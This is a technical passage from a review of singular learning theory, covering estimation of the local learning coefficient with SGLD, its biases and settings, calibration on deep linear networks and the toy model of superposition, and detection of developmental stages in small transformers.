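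Lau and colleagues shuffle the dataset once and go through it in consecutive batches. Each full pass uses every example once, so most of this noise cancels against a baseline computed on the same dataset. Hitchcock and Hoogland compute the baseline from a single batch as well. This is harmless when the loss at the checkpoint is nearly the same for every example, but in the case above it would leave an error of several hundred that more sampling would not remove.

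### The algorithm

The procedure has these inputs:

| Input | Symbol | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | w* | the point at which to estimate the LLC |
| Dataset and loss function | n examples, Lₙ | define the landscape |
| Inverse temperature | β | sets the tolerated rise in loss; originally 1/log n |
| Localization strength | γ | pulls the sampler back to w* |
| Step size | η | scales the gradient steps and the noise |
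| Batch size | m | number of examples per step |
| Chain length and burn-in | T, B | total steps, and early steps to throw away |
| Number of chains | C | independent repetitions |

1. Compute the baseline Lₙ(w*) on the full dataset.
2. Set w to w*.
3. Take the next batch of m examples and compute Lₘ(w) and its gradient.
4. Record Lₘ(w).
5. Draw the noise and update w by the SGLD rule.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there are T recorded losses.
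7. Throw away the first B losses, which come from before the sampler has settled, and average the rest.
8. Subtract the baseline and multiply by nβ.
9. Repeat steps 2 to 8 for each chain, and average the C results.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on β, γ, η and the chain length, and choosing good values for them takes separate work.

The estimator can use a different loss function from the one used in training. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) applies the estimator to agents trained under different settings, using one fixed loss for all of them so that the estimates are comparable.

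The estimate can be negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. This happens when the sampler finds weights with lower loss than the checkpoint. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), which studies networks trained to satisfy physical equations, notes that training does not guarantee an exact minimum. Even a tiny error in the checkpoint can make the estimate negative. If the loss is ½w² and the checkpoint is at w = 0.02 instead of zero, its loss is only 0.0002 too high, but multiplying by nβ makes this 1.7, and the estimate is −1.2 instead of 0.5.

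### How the pull hides shallow directions

Even with perfect sampling at an exact minimum, the pull changes the answer. For the loss ½aw², the local posterior is a bell curve with variance 1/(nβa + γ). The average loss is ½a times this variance, so

λ̂ = ½ · nβa / (nβa + γ)

The true LLC is 1/2 for every positive a. With n = 100,000 and β = 1/log n, the formula gives:

| Steepness (a) | Estimate at γ = 1 | Estimate at γ = 100 | True LLC |
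|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.494 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.499 | 0.448 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.494 | 0.232 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.448 | 0.040 | 0.5 |
| 0.0001 | 0.232 | 0.004 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At finite n, the estimate therefore counts the directions steeper than around a = γ/(nβ), which is 0.0115 at γ = 100. A direction at this threshold counts for half its true value, much steeper ones count almost fully, and much shallower ones hardly count. If n grows while γ stays fixed, the threshold falls to zero and every direction with positive curvature eventually counts. With a fixed dataset, the threshold depends on the choice of γ and β.

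For a quadratic loss with many directions, the contributions add. At γ = 100, a thousand directions with a = 1 contribute 494, close to their true 500, while a million directions with a = 0.0001 contribute about 4,300 instead of 500,000. So an estimated LLC far below half the number of weights does not by itself prove degeneracy in the theory's sense, since many shallow but regular directions would also produce a low estimate.

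A single estimate also cannot distinguish a shallow loss from a degenerate one. At γ = 100, the estimate is about 0.176 both for the degenerate loss w⁴, whose true LLC is 0.25, and for a quadratic loss with a = 0.0063, whose true LLC is 0.5. Repeating the measurement at γ = 1 distinguishes them, giving 0.249 for w⁴ and 0.491 for the quadratic.

### Comparison with Hessian and PAC-Bayes flatness

Researchers measured the flatness of minima long before they estimated LLCs. One common measure is log det H, the logarithm of the determinant of the Hessian. It comes from the Gaussian approximation of the posterior, which gives a free energy of nL + (d/2) log n + ½ log det H. The coefficient of log n is the same at every minimum, so minima with equal loss differ only in the curvature term. At a degenerate minimum, log det H is minus infinity.

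The estimator more closely resembles a measure from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of randomized predictors. That measure is the average rise in loss when Gaussian noise of variance σ² is added to every weight, and it is approximately ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its diagonal entries). As Lau and colleagues observe, λ̂ is also an average rise in loss, but it is multiplied by nβ and averaged over the local posterior. The PAC-Bayes noise is equally large in all directions, whereas the local posterior is narrower in directions where the loss rises steeply and need not be Gaussian.

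The difference is large for ½aw². The table multiplies the PAC-Bayes measure by nβ and sets σ² to 1/γ so both methods allow the same spread where the loss is flat.

| Steepness (a) | Estimated LLC at γ = 100 | PAC-Bayes measure × nβ | ½ log det H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.494 | 43.4 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.232 | 0.434 | −2.3 |
| 0.0001 | 0.004 | 0.004 | −4.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −∞ |

The PAC-Bayes measure keeps rising with steepness, while the estimated LLC levels off at 1/2. The two agree in very shallow directions because the pull determines the spread and the loss has almost no influence. If γ is large enough for this to be true in every direction, the LLC estimator measures the trace of the Hessian. With a weak pull, the estimate approaches a count of directions. So the estimator can behave like an ordinary flatness measure or like the LLC, depending on γ and nβ.

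### What invariance under reparameterization buys

Hessian-based flatness depends on the choice of coordinates, so two ReLU networks may differ in flatness only because they divide their scale differently between layers. Dividing the scale differently does not change the theoretical LLC.

The estimator only partly has this property, because the pull depends on distance in the network's own coordinates. If we substitute w = v/10 into the loss ½w², the model stays the same, but the loss becomes ½ · 0.01 · v², and at γ = 100 the estimate drops from 0.494 to 0.232. A change in the estimate between two checkpoints could therefore come partly from a change in the scale of the weights.

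Furman and Lau tested the estimator on small ReLU networks, rescaling adjacent layers by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude. The estimates stayed constant up to statistical error, but they had to set the preconditioning by hand to match each rescaling, because the sampler would otherwise have needed impractically small steps. Fixed preconditioning changes how quickly the sampler explores each direction, but for small steps it doesn't change the distribution being sampled. The pull therefore stays the same, and the estimate can be invariant to rescaling only where the pull is weak compared with the loss.

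## Calibrating the estimator against known answers

No convergence theorem covers the sampler in deep networks, so researchers test the estimator on models whose exact LLC they can work out. The largest such models are deep linear networks. A stack of matrices can compute only what a single matrix can, but its loss landscape is much more complicated. With one layer, the loss rises quadratically around a single best weight vector, while with two or more layers, the best weights form surfaces that cross each other.

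### An exact formula

In 2024, Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the lowest LLC among the best weights of any deep linear network. If all N layers have width d and the target matrix has rank r, it reduces to

λ = r(2d − r)/2 + [(N + 1)Δ² + a(N − a)] / (4N)

where Δ = d − r, and a is the remainder from dividing Δ by N. The first term covers the r(2d − r) directions in which the product of the matrices can change while keeping its rank, and each counts 1/2. The second term covers the Δ² directions that raise the rank. In a one-layer network these also count 1/2 each, but in a very deep one they contribute only about half as much. For width 100 and rank 50, the formula gives:

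| Layers | Weights | Half the weights | Lowest LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 4,687.5 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 4,437.5 |
| 50 | 500,000 | 250,000 | 4,387.5 |

Adding layers adds weights but lowers the LLC. Lau and colleagues saw the same trend when they applied the formula to random networks with up to 800 hidden layers.

### The first large test

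To test their estimator, Lau and colleagues generated random deep linear networks in six size classes. They chose the number of layers and the widths at random, filled the weight matrices with Gaussian random numbers, and reduced each matrix to a random rank with 50% probability. They then ran each network on random inputs and used the inputs and outputs as its dataset. The weights that generated the data are an exact minimum of the loss, so the sampler could start there.

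| Approximate weights | Layers | Widths | Step size | Steps | Examples | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 5×10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 5×10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1×10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 5×10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 2×10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 93 |
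| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 2×10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 54 |

All the runs used batches of 500 examples and a localization strength of γ = 1. Each estimate used only the last 10% of the steps. The estimates matched the formula closely across the whole range. They also matched it closely when the sampler started from weights that SGD had found in 50,000 training steps, which is closer to how researchers use the estimator. Some chains diverged, partly because all the networks in a size class shared one step size even though their loss landscapes varied a lot.

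Lau and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the test. Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all the best weights, while the sampler started from a random one of them, where the LLC may be higher. They didn't expect the difference to be large, but it can be noticeable. For example, suppose that one matrix in the first table's ten-layer network has rank 50 and the other nine are invertible. Changing that one matrix is then enough to move the product in all 10,000 directions, so the LLC is 5,000. The formula gives 4,437.5, so an estimate that matched it would be 11% too low.

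Furman and Lau also tracked the estimate during training. They trained deep linear networks with five inputs and five outputs from very small initial weights, so that the networks learned a rank-5 target one rank at a time. Most checkpoints in such a run are not minima of the training loss, so they replaced the targets at each checkpoint with the network's own outputs, which makes the checkpoint an exact minimum of the new loss. Each drop in the training loss came with a rise in the estimated LLC.

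It is less clear whether the theoretical LLC rose. If the hidden layers are more than ten units wide, Aoyagi's formula gives 12.5 for every rank from 0 to 5. The LLC can't exceed 12.5 at any point, because the loss depends only on the 25 entries of the product matrix. The chains ran for just 100 steps with a step size of 10⁻⁶, so a weight would drift by only about 0.01 where the loss is flat. In wide networks, then, the estimate must have reflected how steep the loss was very close to the checkpoint. That is still useful for detecting a change in rank, but it doesn't measure the exponent.

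### A benchmark with exact local values

Hitchcock and Hoogland fix the comparison problem by constructing weights whose own LLC they can calculate. They start with matrices that contain only zeros and ones, which makes the rank of every product of neighboring layers easy to find. They then insert a random invertible matrix and its inverse between each pair of layers, and change the basis of the inputs and outputs. These changes make the weights look more realistic without changing the LLC.

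At "special" points, every layer has the same rank as the whole product. These are the most degenerate of the best weights, so Aoyagi's formula applies exactly. At "generic" points, each layer has its own random rank. Computing the LLC there means solving a series of integer optimization problems, based on work by Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Richárd Rimányi. This was feasible only up to about 10,000 weights, while the experiments with special points went up to 100 million.

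The benchmark compares five samplers over a range of step sizes. Each run used a million examples, γ = 1, and 50,000 steps, the first 90% of which were burn-in.

| Sampler | Difference from SGLD | Small networks, both kinds of point | Large networks, special points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD | none | too low at special points, accurate at generic ones | near zero average error only where many runs diverge |
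| RMSProp-SGLD | scales each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients | too high at generic points, slightly too high at special ones | accurate over a wide range of step sizes |
| Adam-SGLD | same scaling, and also averages recent gradients | too high at generic points, slightly too high at special ones | accurate over a wide range of step sizes |
| SGHMC | adds momentum and friction | similar accuracy at both | accurate over a narrower range |
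| SGNHT | adds momentum and adjusts the friction as it goes | similar accuracy at both | accurate over a narrower range |

The SGHMC and SGNHT samplers did best in the small networks. In networks with a million weights or more, RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD did best at special points, although their lead was smaller at 100 million weights than at 10 million. These two overestimate at generic points, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this.

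These errors matter for curves over training because they depend on how degenerate the point is. SGLD makes the most degenerate points look more degenerate than they are. Increasing its step size didn't help much because more runs failed. The two scaled samplers make the less degenerate points look less degenerate than they are. With any of the three, a network that moved from a more degenerate point to a less degenerate one would appear to gain more complexity than it did.

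Many uses only require knowing which of two LLCs is larger, so Hitchcock and Hoogland measured how often a pair of estimates had the same order as the true values. In the larger networks, RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD again did well over a wider range of step sizes, including some too small to give accurate values. This is encouraging, but the test is easier than comparing neighboring checkpoints. Widths in the 10-million class run from 500 to 2,000, so the true LLCs can differ by a factor of ten or more, while two checkpoints from one training run may differ by a few percent.

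The best argument for RMSProp-SGLD is that its failures are easy to notice. When the step size is too large, its loss trace (the batch losses plotted against sampling steps) has large spikes, and its estimates are orders of magnitude above half the number of weights, the highest value an LLC can have. Adam-SGLD gets worse gradually, without an obvious sign. Hitchcock and Hoogland saw a similar advantage over plain SGLD in a small transformer. When the step size was too large, RMSProp-SGLD returned no number, while SGLD could return a plausible but wrong one. The transformer's true LLC is unknown, so they could compare the samplers' stability but not their accuracy.

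Deep linear networks also have only a mild form of degeneracy. At every best weight vector, the LLC is half the codimension, which is the number of directions that lead away from the set of best weights. In general, half the codimension is only an upper bound, and a loss like w⁴ has a lower LLC. A sampler can therefore pass the benchmark without being tested on such a loss. Furman and Lau wrote in 2024 that accuracy in nonlinear networks could not be checked until mathematicians derived more exact values.

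### Exact values for two parameters

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues have since computed exact LLCs for very small models, including much flatter ones. Their algorithm uses the polynomial's Newton polygon, which is the smallest convex region containing the point (i, j) for each term w₁^i w₂^j and everything above and to the right of those points. The line i = j enters this region at a point (δ, δ), and in suitable coordinates the LLC is 1/δ.

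For w₁²w₂⁴, the only point is (2, 4), so the diagonal enters at (4, 4) and the LLC is 1/4. In some coordinates, the diagram gives the wrong LLC. For example, (w₁ + w₂)² expands to terms at (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), which would give an LLC of 1. The correct value is 1/2, because the loss depends only on the sum of the two weights. Replacing w₂ by w₂ − w₁ turns the loss into w₂², and the diagram then gives 1/2. The algorithm keeps making such substitutions until the diagram gives the correct LLC. Earlier versions of the method could run forever on some polynomials. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues proved an upper bound on the number of substitutions needed and found a way to read off the LLC in the cases that used to run forever.

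They compared the exact values with SGLD estimates for small networks that raise their hidden values to a fixed power. Two parameters determine a 2×2 weight matrix, and every layer reuses the same matrix. When the activation squares its input, the results are:

| Layers | Exact LLC | SGLD estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
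| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

All the estimates are too low, and the largest networks produced numerical failures. The estimates fall with depth, as they should, but they don't always put networks with different powers in the right order. At two layers, the exact LLC is 0.188 for third powers and 0.150 for fourth powers, but the estimates are 0.081 and 0.093.

These results don't show the best SGLD can do. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used γ = 1, a step size of 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps per chain throughout. If the loss were flat, a weight would drift by only about 0.3 over such a chain, while the pull would let it spread to about 1, so the chains were probably too short. But anyone who applied one untuned setting to an unfamiliar model could make the same error, and wouldn't notice it without an exact value to compare against.

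The exact method works only for two parameters and for losses that stay within constant factors of a polynomial near the point in question. It could check an estimate for a larger network if all but two weights were frozen and the remaining loss had this form. It can't test how well a sampler works in millions of dimensions. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues know of no algorithm for more parameters that avoids resolving singularities.

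### Choosing the settings

In a network with no known exact answer, researchers have to judge the settings from the sampler's behavior. The following procedure combines the advice of Lau and colleagues with the findings of the benchmark.

1. Set β to 1/log n and choose a small γ, between 1 and 10.
2. Choose one checkpoint and try several step sizes, each about three times the last. Look for a range in which the estimate hardly changes.
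3. Check the acceptance rate, as explained below.
4. Lengthen the chain until the loss trace has risen from the baseline and become flat. Throw away everything before the flat part.
5. Run several chains from the same checkpoint and compare them.
6. Use the same settings for every checkpoint in the comparison, and look at the traces again for signs of trouble.

Step size matters most. Steps that are too small leave the estimate too low, and steps that are too large push it up or make the chain diverge. Larger networks usually need smaller steps and therefore longer chains, so both need retuning for each network size. Changing β or γ between checkpoints would change which shallow directions the estimate counts, so a jump in the curve might come from the settings.

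The acceptance rate comes from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), an exact sampler that proposes the same kind of steps as SGLD but rejects some of them. It is the average probability that MALA would have accepted the steps SGLD took. Lau and colleagues recommend a rate between 0.9 and 0.95, and suggest checking only about one step in twenty to save computation.

Their instructions for reaching this range appear to be reversed. They advise a larger step size when the acceptance rate is below the range and a smaller one when it is above. But smaller steps cause less numerical error, which brings the acceptance rate closer to 1, so a rate below 0.9 calls for a smaller step size and a rate above 0.95 allows a larger, more efficient one. They also describe low acceptance as a sign of high numerical error, which is consistent with this correction. Furman and Lau's paper contains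 the same reversed sentence.

Two more of the printed formulas can cause mistakes. The log-density should be −nβLₙ(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖², but the appendix omits the first minus sign and the second term, which pulls w toward w*. Its formula for MALA's proposals also defines the step size differently from the SGLD rule, so one must use half the SGLD step size there.

Most failures show up in the loss trace or in repeated runs:

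| Sign | Likely cause | Effect on the estimate | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trace is still rising at the end | The chain has not settled | Too low | Run longer, or take larger steps if the acceptance rate allows |
| Spikes, numerical failure, or an estimate above half the number of weights | Steps are too large | Too high, or no estimate | Take smaller steps and run longer |
| The trace falls below the baseline | The checkpoint is not a minimum, or the sampler has escaped to a region with lower loss | Too low, possibly negative | Train further, take smaller steps, shorten the chain or raise γ |
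| The estimate rises sharply when γ is lowered | The pull outweighs the loss in many directions | Too low | Keep the lower γ if the chain stays near the checkpoint |

The remedies can work against each other. A shorter chain or smaller steps may stop the sampler from escaping, but also from settling. Raising γ keeps the sampler close to the checkpoint but hides shallow directions. For such cases, Lau and colleagues suggest keeping γ small, lowering the step size gradually, and lengthening the chain until the trace flattens. If the trace still slopes gently upward, the estimate may be far too low.

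### Comparisons without ground truth

When exact values aren't available, researchers can still test whether the estimate changes in the expected direction. Lau and colleagues did this with entropy-SGD, an optimizer designed to find weights with low local free energy. They trained a network with 1.9 million weights to recognize handwritten digits, 80 times with each optimizer. As expected, entropy-SGD reached weights with a lower estimated LLC than ordinary SGD. Both sets of estimates were around 1,000 and varied little between runs.

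Their larger experiment trained ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. They varied the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.2, the batch size from 16 to 1,024, and the momentum from 0 to 0.9, changing one at a time and running each setting with five random seeds. They tuned the sampler once for each set of experiments, settling on γ = 1, a step size of 2×10⁻⁷, and chains of 2,500 or 3,000 steps. They removed the few negative or divergent estimates by hand.

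Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum all lowered the estimated LLC and raised test accuracy. The training loss fell to almost zero in most runs, so it could not distinguish them. Penalizing large weights also lowered the estimate, even though the sampler used the loss without the penalty.

Lau and colleagues don't treat these numbers as calibrated LLCs, and only compare runs that share an architecture, dataset and sampler settings. Even then, a lower estimate may not mean that the weights are more degenerate. With 50,000 training images, nβ is about 4,600, and at this step size a chain of 3,000 steps is too short to settle in directions with curvature much below 0.5, so the estimate depends mostly on the steeper directions. A high learning rate tends to keep SGD out of steep regions, because its steps overshoot there. The runs with high learning rates may therefore have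 ended at more degenerate weights, or at weights where the loss is less steep, and we can't determine which from these estimates.

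## Testing the theory on a model whose phases can be calculated

The agenda's first sanity check used the toy model of superposition, a small network with more features than hidden dimensions, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022. The model suits SLT because one can work out many of its critical points by hand, along with their losses and some of their LLCs.

### Arrows in a plane

Chen and colleagues used a version with six inputs and two hidden dimensions. The network compresses each input x to two numbers and tries to reconstruct it:

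f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a 2×6 matrix and b contains six biases, so the model has 18 parameters. The data are as sparse as possible, with only one nonzero input in each example. That input is picked at random from the six, and its value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The loss is the mean squared error.

Each column of W is an arrow in the plane that represents one feature. When feature i has value μ, output j is ReLU(μ Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ). If two arrows are at least a right angle apart, their dot product is zero or negative, so with zero biases the two features don't interfere. Features whose arrows are closer interfere. A negative bias can suppress the interference, but it also distorts the network's reconstruction of the intended feature.

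Four arrows of length 1 at right angles form a square. With zero biases, they reproduce four features perfectly and leave out the other two. Each omitted feature appears in one example out of six and has a mean square of 1/3 when it appears, so it adds 1/18 to the loss. The square's loss is therefore 2/18, or 0.111. A pentagon represents five features with some interference, and a hexagon represents all six.

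Chen and colleagues derived a formula for the population loss and proved that these regular polygons are critical points. They catalogued 18 families of critical points for six features, without claiming that the list is complete. Some families differ only in their biases. An unused feature can have a bias of 1/12, the feature's average value, which lowers the loss by 0.007. A corner of a square can also be dead, with a bias so negative that its output is always zero, which raises the loss by 1/18. In their notation, each plus stands for a positive bias and each minus for a dead corner, so 4++− is a square with two positive biases and one dead corner.

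For the hexagon, rotating all the arrows together leaves the loss unchanged, and the loss rises quadratically in the other 17 directions. Each of those 17 contributes 1/2 to the LLC, so the LLC is 8.5. In the pentagon, the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary freely, which leaves 14 quadratic directions and an LLC of 7. If the unused bias is set to 1/12, those three parameters can no longer vary freely, and the LLC is 8.5 again.

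Squares are harder because interference begins exactly at a right angle. The loss is not analytic there, and its second derivatives depend on the direction of approach. With four features, the calculation gives 4, 4.5, 5 or 5.5, depending on the side. For squares with six features, there are only estimates.

| Configuration | Loss | Exact LLC | Estimated LLC (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
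| 4++− | 0.1528 | unknown | 4.1 (0.7) |
| 4 (plain square) | 0.1111 | unknown | 5.3 (0.04) |
| 4+ | 0.1042 | unknown | 5.8 (1.5) |
| 5 (pentagon) | 0.0687 | 7 | 7.7 (0.9) |
| 5+ | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 9.9 (1.3) |
| 6 (hexagon) | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 9.0 (0.6) |

### The posterior moves from pentagon to hexagon

The hexagon's loss is 0.02055 lower than the pentagon's, and its LLC is 1.5 higher. With these two gaps alone, the free energies cross at about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues also included a constant for the prior, a standard bell curve that favors small weights. The hexagon has longer arrows and larger biases, which adds 2.75 to its free energy. The crossing is then where

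0.02055 n = 1.5 log n + 2.75

which gives n = 601. If the two shapes shared the whole posterior, the hexagon's share would rise from 14% at 500 examples to 86% at 700.

To test this, they sampled the posterior with the No-U-Turn sampler, a standard method for small models. For each dataset size, they drew ten datasets and ran six chains on each, keeping 3,000 samples per dataset. They classified each sample by the number of corners in its shape and the number of positive biases, then inspected clusters of samples to check the classification. The hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples. In a five-feature version, the posterior moved from the square to the pentagon, and 4+ never dominated, as the formula predicted.

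The predicted crossing at 601 examples agrees well with the sampled result, but the prediction is only approximate. The constant term shifts the crossing by more than 150 examples and includes only the prior's contribution, because the other constant terms are poorly understood. The paper's equations are also inconsistent, since the printed probability model uses half the squared error and the calculation uses all of it. With half, the predicted crossing would be near 1,320 examples. The sampled result therefore supports the formula only if the sampler used the full squared error, and the paper doesn't make clear whether it did.

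The comparison also works only over a limited range of dataset sizes. Below about 400 examples, many samples were far from any known critical point. At 4,000 examples, most chains stayed in the shape where they started, so the measured shares reflected the starting points more than the posterior.

### What SGD does

In one set of training runs, Chen and colleagues started SGD near a square, with a little noise, and trained on 1,000 examples for 4,500 epochs (passes through the data). They chose this start to make transitions easier to see. Even so, of the runs from 30 random seeds, their appendix shows only seven with a transition. In another set, they started 400 runs from samples of the posterior at 100 examples. These runs leveled off at losses that matched those of the catalogued critical points.

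In a typical run, the network went from 4++− to 4+ and then to the pentagon. The loss fell at each step while the estimated LLC rose, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". The same was true of every transition they observed:

| Path taken by SGD | Does the posterior make the same transitions? |
|---|---|
| 4++−−− → 4+−− → 4− | inconclusive for the first step, probably for the second |
| 4+−−− → 4−− | inconclusive |
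| 4++−− → 4+− → 4 | probably, for both steps |
| 4++− → 4+ → 5 → 5+ | probably, for all three steps |

In all of these except the last step to 5+, the network starts to reproduce one more feature.

The right-hand column shows the results of testing the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which predicts that every dynamical transition has a corresponding Bayesian one. Chen and colleagues mostly tested it by comparing free energy curves, not by sampling. In the two inconclusive cases, the curves would cross at very small sample sizes, where the free energy formula is least reliable. For 4+−−− → 4−−, the estimated LLCs differ by 0.07, with standard deviations of nearly 0.9, and the curves cross at about 14 examples.

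The hypothesis makes a stronger prediction for a sequence of transitions. If we ignore constants, a crossing happens where n/log n equals the LLC gap divided by the loss gap. This ratio should therefore increase along a path if training passes through the phases in the same order as the posterior. For 4++− → 4+ → 5 → 5+, the ratios are about 34, 35 and 216. They increase as predicted, but the uncertainty in the square's LLC is far too large to distinguish 34 from 35.

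In this analysis, a swap in the free-energy ranking of two regions counts as a Bayesian transition even if neither region dominates the posterior. The free energies of 5 and 5+ cross near 1,600 examples, when the hexagon already has almost all the posterior probability and each pentagon has less than a hundred-millionth of it. This crossing is the antecedent for the step between 5 and 5+.

Conversely, SGD never made the posterior's main transition, from pentagon to hexagon. The hypothesis allows this. A likely reason is that the pentagon's sixth output is zero for every input, so the gradient gives SGD no way to start using it.

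### Trouble with the estimator

Chen and colleagues could not know in advance which critical points a run would visit, so they used a step size of 0.001, γ = 1 and 500 sampler steps throughout each run. Near the most degenerate squares, these settings often gave negative estimates because the sampler moved to another configuration with lower loss during the measurement.

For the estimates in the first table, the researchers used 5,000 examples, γ = 0.1 and 10,000 steps, and chose the step size by hand for each group of three critical points with similar loss. They ran ten chains from each point and threw out any chain in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the starting point. They adjusted the step size until most chains passed this test.

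The resulting estimates are 6% to 17% too high at all three points where the exact LLC is known. The estimates for 5+ and the hexagon exceed the upper limit of 9, which is half the number of weights.

Tuning each group separately also makes the groups harder to compare. The step size ranged from 5×10⁻⁷ for the most degenerate squares to 5×10⁻⁵ for the pentagons and hexagon. Where the loss is flat, 10,000 steps move a weight by about 0.07 at the smallest step size and 0.7 at the largest. Smaller steps alone can lower the estimate, so they may explain some of the low values at degenerate squares. They probably don't explain the whole pattern, because the critical points came out in the same order in the runs with one fixed step size.

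Choosing settings still takes trial and error. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes trying different values of the step size, nβ and γ, and inspecting loss traces until one combination works at every selected checkpoint. Using one combination avoids the comparison problem, but such a combination may not exist for a run that passes through points as different as these squares and pentagons.

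### How much the first check established

The experiments gave good evidence that a small neural network can have a Bayesian phase transition at a moderate sample size, roughly where the free energy formula predicts. They also showed that the loss during SGD training levels off at the same kinds of critical points around which the posterior concentrates, and that the estimator can rank those points by degeneracy even when its values are wrong.

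The evidence for a link between the two kinds of transition is weaker. In the six-feature model, sampling the posterior did not clearly confirm any transition observed in SGD. The sampled transition, from pentagon to hexagon, never appeared in training. Nearly all the transitions that did appear involve squares, where the exact LLC is unknown and the loss is not analytic, although the theorem requires it to be.

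Experiments on this model also can't establish whether the LLC reveals anything that the loss doesn't. The model's transitions are already visible as drops in the loss, and drawing six arrows is enough to identify each configuration. In a large network, the total loss may not show the transitions, and nobody has a catalogue of the critical points.

Neubauer and Assis reproduced the original results and then varied the sparsity over about 4,000 runs, using inputs of 0 and 1 instead of continuous values. Solutions with lower loss generally had higher estimated LLCs, though they warn that the absolute estimates mean little because they depend heavily on the sampler settings. Even with very sparse data, where hexagons were best, runs that started from a square seldom reached one. Features that began with a small arrow and a large negative bias often stayed dead throughout training. A few extra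 runs suggested that a larger learning rate would have produced more hexagons, so the transitions that occur in training depend on the optimizer as well as on the critical points.

The theory's trade-off between loss and complexity doesn't predict how long a transition takes. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) used a formula from chemistry to predict this time from the change in free energy, and tested it on 60 runs of the toy model. The fitted line sloped upward when the method for detecting transitions smoothed the loss curve, and downward when a simpler method left the curve unsmoothed. Lakkapragada called the result inconclusive.

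Other work has tried to connect SGD directly to the posterior. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) models the long-run motion of SGD as diffusion through a porous space whose geometry depends on the learning coefficient, and reports experiments that support this. It leaves adaptive optimizers, which adjust the step size for each weight, to future work. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still describes the theory as exact for Bayesian learning but not directly for SGD.

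*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies much larger versions of the toy model, including networks with 10,000 features and 200 hidden dimensions, but it doesn't use "phase" in SLT's sense. Its phases are the different outcomes of finished training as the settings vary, so its phase diagrams don't test whether the posterior jumps as data accumulate or whether SGD follows it.

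## Locating stage boundaries from training checkpoints

Transformers have no catalogue of phases like the toy model's, so researchers have to find their stages from the curve of LLC estimates. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2025) presents a procedure for this and applies it to two small transformers.

Their language model has two layers of attention heads and about 3.4 million weights. They trained it for 50,000 steps to predict the next token in text from the Pile, a large public dataset. The second network has about 52,000 weights, and they trained it for 500,000 steps on in-context linear regression. Each input lists up to eight pairs (x, y) that follow one random linear rule with some noise, and the network predicts each y from its x and the earlier pairs.

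### Why boundaries sit on plateaus

The LLC stays the same while the posterior remains in one region of weight space and changes when the posterior moves to another. Hoogland and colleagues expect a similar pattern in training, where the estimated LLC levels off when the network settles briefly near one solution and rises or falls as it moves to the next. They therefore treat each plateau as a boundary and the period of change between two plateaus as a stage. In the toy run from 4++− through 4+ to the pentagon, each move would be a stage, and the time spent at 4+ would be the boundary between them. The procedure reduces each plateau to a single training step, however long the plateau lasts.

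The word "stage" comes from developmental biology. The paper's first version, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), explains that "phase transition" wrongly suggests a sudden change.

The case for this rule is weaker in transformers than in the toy model. The language model's test loss has no clear plateaus, so there is little sign that training passes near critical points of the loss. In the first version of their paper, Hoogland and colleagues suggested that, at a boundary, part of the network may be at a critical point for part of the data while the rest keeps learning. They offered this as a working hypothesis and justified the procedure by its results.

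### The procedure

1. Choose the checkpoints. Networks change fastest early on, so checkpoints should be closer together there. For the regression network, Hoogland and colleagues used 190, of which 100 were evenly spaced in training time and 90 in log time. For the language model, they saved one every 10 steps and mostly used one in ten of those.
2. Estimate the LLC at every checkpoint with the same sampler settings, resetting the random seed each time.
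3. Fit a Gaussian process to the estimates. This is a statistical method that draws a smooth curve by assuming that values at nearby times are similar.
4. Compute the slope of the fitted curve against the logarithm of the training step.
5. Mark every step where the slope is zero. These are the curve's peaks and valleys.
6. Mark near-plateaus too. A step counts if the absolute slope has a local minimum there and is below a chosen tolerance.

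Resetting the seed gives every checkpoint the same batches and the same sequence of random noise. A batch that pushes the estimate up at one checkpoint probably does so at the next, so the error largely cancels in the slope. Hoogland and colleagues found that this made the curve smoother without changing its overall shape. Resetting the seed also makes the curve look more certain than it is, because errors common to all the checkpoints no longer show up as scatter.

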